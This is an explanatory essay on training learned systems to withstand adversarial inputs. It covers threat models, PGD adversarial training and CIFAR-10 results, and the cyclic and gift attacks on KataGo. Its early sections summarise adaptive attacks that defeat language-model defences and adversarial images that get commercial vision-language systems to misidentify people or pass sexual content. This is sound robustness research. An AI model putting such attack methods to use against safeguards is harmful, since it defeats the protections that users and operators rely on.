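# Training a Learned System to Withstand Arbitrary Adversarial Inputs

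## What an adversarial input is and what it means to be protected

An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a learned system fail. It can be a photograph with faint noise added, an advertisement worded to get past a spam filter, or a message that gets a chatbot to give forbidden instructions. Researchers were studying such inputs to spam filters by 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make image-recognition networks mislabel pictures they had labelled correctly, and thousands of papers on attack and defence followed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that most of the proposed defences were broken soon after publication. Nobody has yet shown how to protect a general-purpose system against every input it could receive.

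### Attack as search

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe its core, the model, as a parametric function, which is a formula that maps inputs to outputs, with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, Google's image classifier Inception learned its categories from millions of labelled pictures. We write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output on input $x$ with parameters $\theta$. Training also needs a loss function $L(f_\theta(x), y)$, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer $y$. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the direction of change that lowers the loss. The training program shifts all the parameters a little in that direction, then repeats with the next batch of examples.

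An attacker can run the same procedure on the input. The parameters stay fixed, and the gradient now shows whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the loss. Training minimises the average loss over $\theta$, while an attack maximises $L(f_\theta(x'), y)$ over inputs $x'$ in some allowed set $A$.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave the standard demonstration in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A network correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a search adjusts the pixels, the network labels what looks like the same photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Carlini granted that nobody has a motive to cause this particular error, but the search is surprisingly easy by the standards of computer security. A compiled program has no gradient that leads to its bugs, so people have to find them one at a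 time, whereas anyone who can train a neural network can attack it with the same tools.

This method works less well on text, because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a tiny amount, and because no formula measures whether an answer is harmful. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models. Attacking text is still a search, however. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human trial and error as versions of one loop, in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results and revises.

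A system with almost perfect accuracy can still make errors for the search to find. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, retells an experiment that shows this. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After a million training points, it made no errors on ten million samples. Its decision boundary was still wrong along most axes, cutting inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so mislabelled points exist on the spheres themselves. The original paper, *Adversarial Spheres*, proves that on this dataset any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere is vulnerable to perturbations of size $O(1/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A perturbation here is a change to an ordinary input that stays within a stated size limit.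 The theorem covers only spheres, but it shows that errors can be very rare and still lie close to almost every correctly classified input, so sampling can miss errors that a search can find.

### What the attacker may send, know and spend

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker may send, what they know and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal, because causing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any wrong answer. They consider the threat model part of the defence, because without one no experiment could refute the defender's claim. The threat model also determines the meaning of the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or targets on which an attack causes the intended failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical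 world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models because they measure different risks.

An attacker's knowledge of the model is usually classed as white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, or black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Some black-box attackers see the model's numerical scores for each possible output, and others see only the final answer.

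Hiding a model's parameters gives only limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute that imitates the hidden model, find inputs that make the substitute fail, and send them to the original. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot) explains that these inputs very often work on the original too. Commercial systems still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only publicly available models and submitted them to six commercial systems that answer questions about pictures, from the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation. In hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or let sexual content through, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Evaluators therefore usually follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography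 that the defender should assume the attacker knows the whole design. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, provided it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

Researchers disagree more about how much computing to grant the attacker. Nasr and colleagues grant a great deal, because they think an evaluation should measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker's resources. They hold that a defence has no real computational security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort as part of an attacker's capability and argues that practical limits make the model of the attacker more realistic. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because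 the appropriate limit depends on the consequences of failure. The cost of renting a cluster for a day may be enough to deter casual fraud against a shop, but it is not enough to protect a system whose single failure would be a catastrophe.

The most important assumption is that the attacker is adaptive, meaning they know the defence and design the attack against it. In the same talk, Carlini attacked a defence published that year at a leading security conference. The classifier's accuracy was 92% on unaltered images and rose under the defenders' own attack, which should not happen if an attack works. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded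 more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends largely on who moves first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of it and train on them. Once the defender has deployed a fixed model, the attacker has the advantage.

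### Ordinary inputs, perturbations and arbitrary inputs

Claims of good behaviour can cover three quite different classes of input.

The narrowest set of inputs consists of random draws from the same source as the training examples. Accuracy on a held-out test set measures behaviour only on these inputs.

Perturbations are the most studied class of adversarial input. The attacker starts with an ordinary input $x$ and may change it to any $x'$ with $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the limit. A common limit for small images lets each colour value change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy is accuracy when every test input is replaced by its worst allowed version. Nobody can check every allowed version, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the system still classifies correctly. The measured figure is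 therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and a better attack can only lower it.

Arbitrary inputs are everything the system can receive, whether or not it resembles the training data.

Detectors of explicit images face attacks that the middle class leaves out. An advertiser trying to get pornography past a detector has no reason to keep the alterations faint, because the intended audience does not mind them. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese social platforms and found over 4,000 explicit advertisements that had been visibly distorted to evade detection. Of these, 35.6% passed all four of the widely used detectors the team tested. That is not the success rate of a typical attempt, because the team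 counted only images that had already got past at least one detector. Still, these were working attacks by people with money at stake, and they did not depend on small changes. Even perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would not guarantee protection against distortions this large.

Researchers limited the size of the change so that the classifier's right answer would stay the same. Without a limit, an attacker could "succeed" by replacing the cat with a dog, which changes the right answer. Rando and colleagues observe that this reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot that must never produce certain content, because that requirement holds for every input and an attacker may use any wording. They consider resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for security, and still largely unsolved.

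In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues went further and ranked attackers by how much freedom they have, from those who may make only indistinguishable changes, through those who must preserve some content or deliver a working payload, to those who may send anything. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. For example, somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly. The attacks by Zhang and colleagues are now a fair counterexample, because when a person asks a chatbot about a picture they can both see, the deception works only if the person notices nothing. Small perturbations therefore do matter in practice, but they are one part of what an attacker may send.

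A test set of photographs covers very little of the space of images that a standard network classifies confidently. Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many independent directions of variation exist among the images that such a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. For small colour images with 3,072 values each, they estimated about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same classes. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the images that the network confidently calls cats but no human would vastly outnumber the images of actual cats. Even the most robust networks in the study had this defect.

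An error rate also stops being a useful measure of protection when an attacker can choose any input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who has found one erroneous example can repeat it. A system that is right on all but one input in a trillion can therefore have an error rate of 100% under attack.

### Four strengths of protection

For a given threat model, let $F$ be the set of allowed inputs on which the system fails. "Protected" can then mean any of four things, ordered from weakest to strongest.

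The weakest form of protection is low average error, meaning that an ordinary input falls in $F$ with some small probability $p$. The next is resistance to known attacks, meaning that no method on a stated list produces a member of $F$. A stronger property is that failing inputs are hard to find. $F$ may contain many inputs, but any attacker with a budget below some bound $B$ has only a negligible chance of finding one, even with methods nobody has thought of yet. A good password works this way, because a correct guess exists but finding it would take too many attempts. The strongest property is that $F$ is empty, and a defence that achieves this is a complete defence.

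If $F$ is empty, the other kinds of protection follow. If finding a failure takes a lot of effort, average error must also be low, provided that the threat model allows ordinary inputs, because an attacker can simply sample inputs at random. If each sample fails with probability $p$, then $n$ samples include a failure with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so an attacker needs only about $1/p$ samples to have a good chance of finding one. The reverse implications do not hold. A system that fails once in a billion inputs has very low average error, and by the same formula a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a directed search may find it in minutes.

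Defence papers most often report resistance to known attacks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had resisted such attacks.

A system that does nothing easily satisfies all four properties. If failure means harmful output, for example, a system that refuses every request has an empty $F$. A claim of protection is therefore meaningful only if it comes with a measure of how useful the system remains on ordinary inputs.

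### Proof, and finding the flaws first

To achieve the stronger kinds of protection, a defender can generally prove that failures are absent or that an attacker can't reach them, or can look for failures and fix them before an attack.

A certificate is a proof that a system behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Certificates are appealing because they cover attacks nobody has invented yet. Cryptography uses similar arguments, which cover every attacker below a given computing power, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. For a learned system, somebody must first define the set of inputs and what counts as failure on it, which is difficult. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) noted that verifiers at the time showed only that a network's label stays constant in a small neighbourhood of one particular input,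 and that nobody can list all the inputs whose neighbourhoods matter. There is also no agreed formal definition of "harmful text" to use in a proof.

Finding and fixing failures doesn't require such a definition, only a person or system that can recognise a failure. The defender attacks the system, collects the inputs that work, and usually trains on them, which is called adversarial training. Testing that finds $n$ failures establishes that at least $n$ exist, as Goodfellow and Papernot put it, but security requires an upper bound on the number of failures. Repairs may also protect against only some kinds of attack. In their companion post, Goodfellow and Papernot report that models trained to resist fast one-step attacks usually still failed against slower iterative ones, and they compare the process to a game of whack-a-mole. The defender has to find every flaw within the attacker's reach,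 because the attacker needs only one.

The first question about any defence is whether it is feasible to train and leaves the system useful. If so, could the defender ever know that the defence is complete? If it is incomplete, would an attacker more capable than the defender find what the defender missed?

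## Training on the worst inputs a search can find

Adversarial training runs the attacker's search during training. For each parameter update, the training program looks for a way to alter each example so that the current model gets it badly wrong, then trains the model on the altered version. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in image classifiers facing small perturbations, with about a decade of results to compare.

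### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\right]$$

For an example $x$ with right answer $y$, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed version $x'$ can cause, and an attacker tries to find that version. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over examples. The outer minimum is the lowest value this average can take, and the trainer tries to find the parameters that reach it. The objective's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every input, no allowed perturbation would fool the model, however the attacker looked for one.

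Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large neural network. In practice, the program finds an $x'$ with high loss, treats it as the maximum, and updates the parameters as if it were an ordinary training example. Under Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the maximising point, so this update should lower the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold here, because the loss has kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

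### The inner search

The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative of the loss, hence the name.) For a limit of $\epsilon$ on the change to each coordinate, it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
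4. If a coordinate is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and train on the result.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\right)$$

The search uses only the sign of the gradient because each coordinate has its own limit, so the attacker loses nothing by changing every coordinate as much as allowed. Mądry and colleagues trained on images whose colour values run from 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 on the change to each value and seven search steps of size 2.

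A seven-step search may not get close to the true maximum. To study this, the team took examples from two image datasets and ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each. The searches ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that an isolated point with much higher loss could still exist where a gradient search wouldn't find it.

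### A linear example

A reader can work through the whole process by hand for a classifier that multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates, every weight is 0.1, and an input whose correct label is "positive" scores 0.5, which is its margin. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

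Lowering one coordinate by 0.1 reduces the score by only $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. Lowering all 100 reduces it by 1.0, so the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the answer flips. In general the attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which grows with the number of coordinates even though the limit on each stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains in this way why faint changes can have such a large effect. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, it misclassified 99%.

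Random noise of the same size is far less dangerous. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.1, a fifth of what it would take to flip the answer. Training on noise is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on noisy digits and another on attacked digits. The noise-trained network misclassified at least 86% of attacked test images, compared with 17.9% for the adversarially trained one.

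To see how training changes the weights, suppose that ten of the coordinates carry a strong signal, with value 0.32, and the other ninety carry a faint one, with value 0.02. They sum to 5, which gives the score of 0.5. The attack changes these values to 0.22 and −0.08, so the faint coordinates now have the wrong sign. With the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for margin $m$, and a learning rate of 1, one gradient step adds to each weight its coordinate's value times $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.62 for the attacked input, so the weights on the strong coordinates rise to $0.1+0.62\times0.22\approx0.237$, and those on the faint ones fall to $0.1-0.62\times0.08\approx0.050$.

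| | Strong weights | Faint weights | Clean margin | Most the attacker can remove | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| One step on the clean input | 0.221 | 0.108 | 0.90 | 1.19 | −0.29 |
| One step on the attacked input | 0.237 | 0.050 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A training step on the clean input raises the weight on every signal that helped, including faint ones. This improves the clean margin, but it also lets an attacker do more damage by changing the faint signals. Training on the attacked input instead lowers the weights on signals smaller than the attacker's allowance, since the attacker can reverse them. The classifier loses a little clean margin but now classifies the worst-case input correctly.

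One step of the search finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, but generally not for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are significantly less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, so a search that recomputes the gradient at each step can find worse inputs than a single step would.

### Why the search has to run inside the training loop

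A stored attack can stop being the worst one when the weights change, so the search has to be repeated during training, even though collecting attacks once and reusing them would take much less computation. In the linear example, if training continues on the same stored input, the faint weights drop below zero after two more steps. The attacker should now raise the faint coordinates, but the stored input still has them lowered. Its margin is 1.01, while the true worst-case margin is 0.76. A fresh search would have started raising those coordinates as soon as the weights changed sign.

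The gap is much wider in real networks. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained classifier on perturbations from three sources, using the same seven-step search each time. The classifier was right on 87.3% of unaltered images, 86.0% of images perturbed to fool an ordinarily trained copy of the network, and 64.2% of those perturbed to fool a separately trained robust copy. When the search ran on the network itself, accuracy fell to 50.0%. Testing only with stored attacks on ordinary networks would have made the problem look almost solved.

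Training with a weak search can also fail because the model can lower its loss on attacked examples by making the search find weaker attacks, instead of by learning to resist them. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) described this problem in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The search follows the model's own gradients, so training can bend the loss surface near each example until a one-step search no longer finds a strong attack. They found this in an image classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained against one-step attacks. The one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of images when computed on the classifier itself, but on 36.3% when computed on a different, undefended network. An attacker who couldn't see the model did better than one who could, which means the model's gradients had become misleading.

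Tramèr and colleagues added perturbations computed on other networks to the training data. Those networks stay fixed during training, so the model can't learn to weaken the perturbations. The resulting classifier won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the models, so this method is useful against such attackers. The supporting theorem bounds the error only for future attacks that are not much stronger than the ones in training. Mądry and colleagues report that PGD still reliably breaks such networks when the attacker has their parameters. Protection against a white-box attacker seems to need a strong search on the current model, repeated throughout training.

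### Results on CIFAR-10 since 2017

The standard test is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The limit is again 8/255. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under a twenty-step search. Later results were measured with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses for all its entries.

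By 2024, robust accuracy had passed 70%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with 93.68% on unaltered images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised that to 75.28% without retraining, by adding an operation to the finished network that replaces an internal value with its average whenever the two are close. The theory is that attackers exploit small variations that carry little information. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues used a different type of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* and obtained 74.97%, with 95.76% on unaltered images. In July 2026, 75.28% was still the top figure on the RobustBench leaderboard, and the newest model there dated from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*).

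These figures depend on the quality of the search that produced them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of defence, which combines a network's predictions for an image at several noisy resolutions. Its reported 62% on CIFAR-10 fell to 11% under adaptive attacks. Adversarially trained models have a better record, but the 75.28% also calls for some caution. The added operation passes back no gradient for the values it flattens, which can hamper a gradient search.

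The improvement since 2017 has taken an enormous amount of data, because much of the resistance a network learns on its training images doesn't carry over to new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) reports that a network trained with PGD can reach about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. Theory suggests that robust learning can need more examples. The paper cites a result on telling apart two clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, where ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples and robust learning needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

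CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use image generators to make more. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one network trained only on real images had 56.85% robust accuracy under a forty-step search. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, the same network reached 73.77%, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from also using an image generator's internal representations as a training signal.

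The computing demands are just as high. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step search multiplies the computation in each training iteration by nine. Their best model, which classifies tiny pictures into ten categories, used 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues got from 71.31% to 74.97% by using a larger network and training it for five times as many passes.

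Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with the best conventional classifier, which scores 99.5% on such images. The models scored 12 points lower on average, and the most robust scored 5.9 points lower. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. The average loss was 7.6 points relative to conventional networks of the same or similar design. The loss is larger on harder tasks. On a version of the dataset with 100 classes, the most robust model classified 75.13% of unaltered images and 44.78% of attacked ones correctly.

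### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked what would happen if researchers kept spending more. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted the loss with a formula whose core is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results ($D$ and $\alpha$ have other meanings in the earlier formulas). Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. According to the fit, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

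Part of the remaining 10% came from a fault in the test. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. They judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer matched its label. In some, the attack had produced a recognisable animal of the wrong class. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the invalid images removed, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%.

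The 96% figure comes from only three colleagues, and the attack targeted the network rather than them, so it does not measure how well people resist attacks designed for people. The forecast of $10^{30}$ operations also extends the trend nine orders of magnitude beyond the team's largest run, for one family of networks and one way of training. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that a better method could change it. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that scaling up the existing training method will close the gap.

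### Perturbation types absent from training

All of these models were trained and tested under the same limit. Another common limit applies to the straight-line distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench sets it at 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Under this limit, an attacker who changes only one colour value can move it by half its range, about sixteen times as far as 8/255 permits. But changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, which exceeds the straight-line limit. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a search through one misses part of the other.

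Making a system more resistant to one type of attack can even make it less resistant to another. Suppose the attacker of the linear classifier may change only a few coordinates, but each by a full 1.0. The attacker must change five coordinates to flip the answer before training, but only four after the step on the attacked input, because that step concentrated the weight on the strong coordinates.

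The evidence from real networks is mixed. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier kept good accuracy under fairly large perturbations measured by straight-line distance, a type it had never trained on. But its accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations of the type it had trained on went slightly over the training limit. Tramèr and colleagues noted that even the strongest guarantees for digit classifiers don't extend to attackers left out of training. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under three measures of distance exposed worst-case failures that a single measure had hidden.

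Many changes that preserve a picture's content are large under all of these measures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifts of hue and saturation cut image classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Rotating or sliding the image can also cause errors. These findings aren't specific to adversarially trained networks, but they show how much lies outside the set the standard search explores.

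### The limits of the search

The main objection to adversarial training is that it covers only what its search covers, even within the stated limit. The loss on any input the search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, and reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the maximum falls too. Certificates use an upper bound instead. Outside the limit, training offers no direct assurance.

Widening the search to arbitrary inputs adds another difficulty, because training needs a right answer for every input the search finds. With small perturbations, the program copies the answer from the original photograph. Copying already fails for some images at 8/255, as the 727 invalid ones show, and an input that resembles no labelled example has no answer to copy. A person or system would have to judge each such input, and would need to be reliable on the strange inputs that a search tends to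 produce.

Defenders of the method can reply that a model doesn't have to see every failure to learn from some of them, and that a broader search may teach it something general. There is evidence for this. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network only on seven-step PGD, but it was about as accurate against a differently designed attack (46.8%) as against a longer run of PGD (45.8%). Salvatore and colleagues' earlier finding was that networks confidently assign vast numbers of meaningless images to familiar classes, but across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted such images along fewer independent directions. Training on small changes to photographs seems to go with better behaviour on images far from any photograph, although this is only a correlation.

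It is less clear how much a broader search would achieve. The linear classifier can't be at its best against both small changes everywhere and large changes in a few places, because the first calls for concentrated weights and the second for weights that are spread out. A deep network has more capacity to handle both, but each added type of attack needs its own search during training, and a single type already strains the available compute on CIFAR-10. The reply would be easier to test in a setting where the attacker may use any input and there is no dispute about what counts as a failure. Go is one such setting, since an opponent may play any legal move and the rules decide who has lost.

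## What happened when Go programs were trained against their attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because it looks like an easy place to build a system that withstands arbitrary inputs. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves, of which there are at most 362 per turn, counting a pass. Resisting a hostile opponent is also part of playing Go well, so in principle a program shouldn't have to give up ordinary strength to gain resistance, as image classifiers do. The programs' best-known weakness is also simple enough that a novice can be taught to defend against it.

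In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

Most of the experiments targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then plays out those moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions that follow. Search is measured in visits per move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64. KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself.

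### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters or gradients. It started from random parameters and first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win. In its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

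The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The team blocked this with a hard-coded rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which found the cyclic attack. In this attack, the attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and the capture usually decides the game.

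This attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 KataGo network searching 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million visits. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the method from its games and used it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs without a computer's help. The defense, which is just as easy to learn, is to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent closes in.

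KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained the mistake in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players use a rule of thumb about who controls the points at an eye's corners to judge whether the eye is real. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such loops are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges the loops. People can be fooled too, but they usually learn quickly once somebody explains the idea.

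### Three measures of robustness

An image classifier's robust accuracy depends on a limit on how much an attacker can change the image, and Go has no obvious counterpart to that limit. Tseng and colleagues used three other measures.

A system is human-robust in a given environment if a person of ordinary skill could not improve its results by taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer. The person gets no hindsight, and an improvement counts only if it is consistent and deliberate. A Go program fails this test if it loses a game that an amateur would reliably have won by taking over for a few moves.

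A program's training-compute robustness at level $p$ is the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats it in at least a fraction $1-p$ of games while using no more computation per move than it does. Experiments can only give an upper bound, since another way of training an attacker may need less computation. A program beats a copy of itself half the time, so its robustness at the 50% level can't exceed the computation used to train it. If the attacker can copy the program's parameters, this robustness is zero.

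Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's results improve when it searches more deeply. As a baseline, the team used the victim's games against a copy of itself whose search budget was fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, the victim is poor at using search to correct the mistake the attacker exploits.

### Training on hand-made positions

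In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other configurations. After a year of this training, the network no longer lost to the original attacker.

Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the December 2023 network. They started one from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had discovered rings, so that it would be more likely to find a different attack. It found what the team named the gift attack, which uses a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the move is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the attacker's seemingly dead groups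 comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses. The network had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits after training with 6% as much computation as the victim.

Another attacker, made by further training an earlier cyclic attacker, used a new version of the ring to win 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Training on hand-made examples had stopped the old attack but had not corrected the general mistake.

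Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero over 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. The team then trained another attacker, which got the May network to build a larger, oblong ring. This attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

This last attacker also beat the old December network more often than the cyclic attacker trained on that network had, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. The weakness it exploited therefore existed before the February repair, and the previous search had missed it. Training does little to push an attacker toward a second method once it has one that wins, so each search may reveal only a small part of a network's weaknesses.

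### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The team's second defence repeated the search for attacks as the victim changed, much as min-max training does for image classifiers at every update. But finding one attack in Go takes hundreds of GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day on a single graphics processor, here Nvidia's V100), so the team had enough compute for only nine rounds.

Training started with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic attacker as its opponent. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The attacker then trained to beat the victim, whose weights stayed fixed.

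The victim soon won more than 95% of its games against each new attacker when it searched 256 visits, and the final victim also beat all the earlier attackers. But the victim rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though these attackers were poor players. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the victim.

After the last round of defence, the team trained the attacker once more. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Its training, including all earlier rounds, used 26% as much computation as the victim's.

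That attacker had practised against every intermediate version of the victim, an advantage an outsider would lack. The team therefore also trained two attackers against only the finished victim. One used less than 5% of the victim's training computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits, while the other used 9% and won 91%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5% of games.

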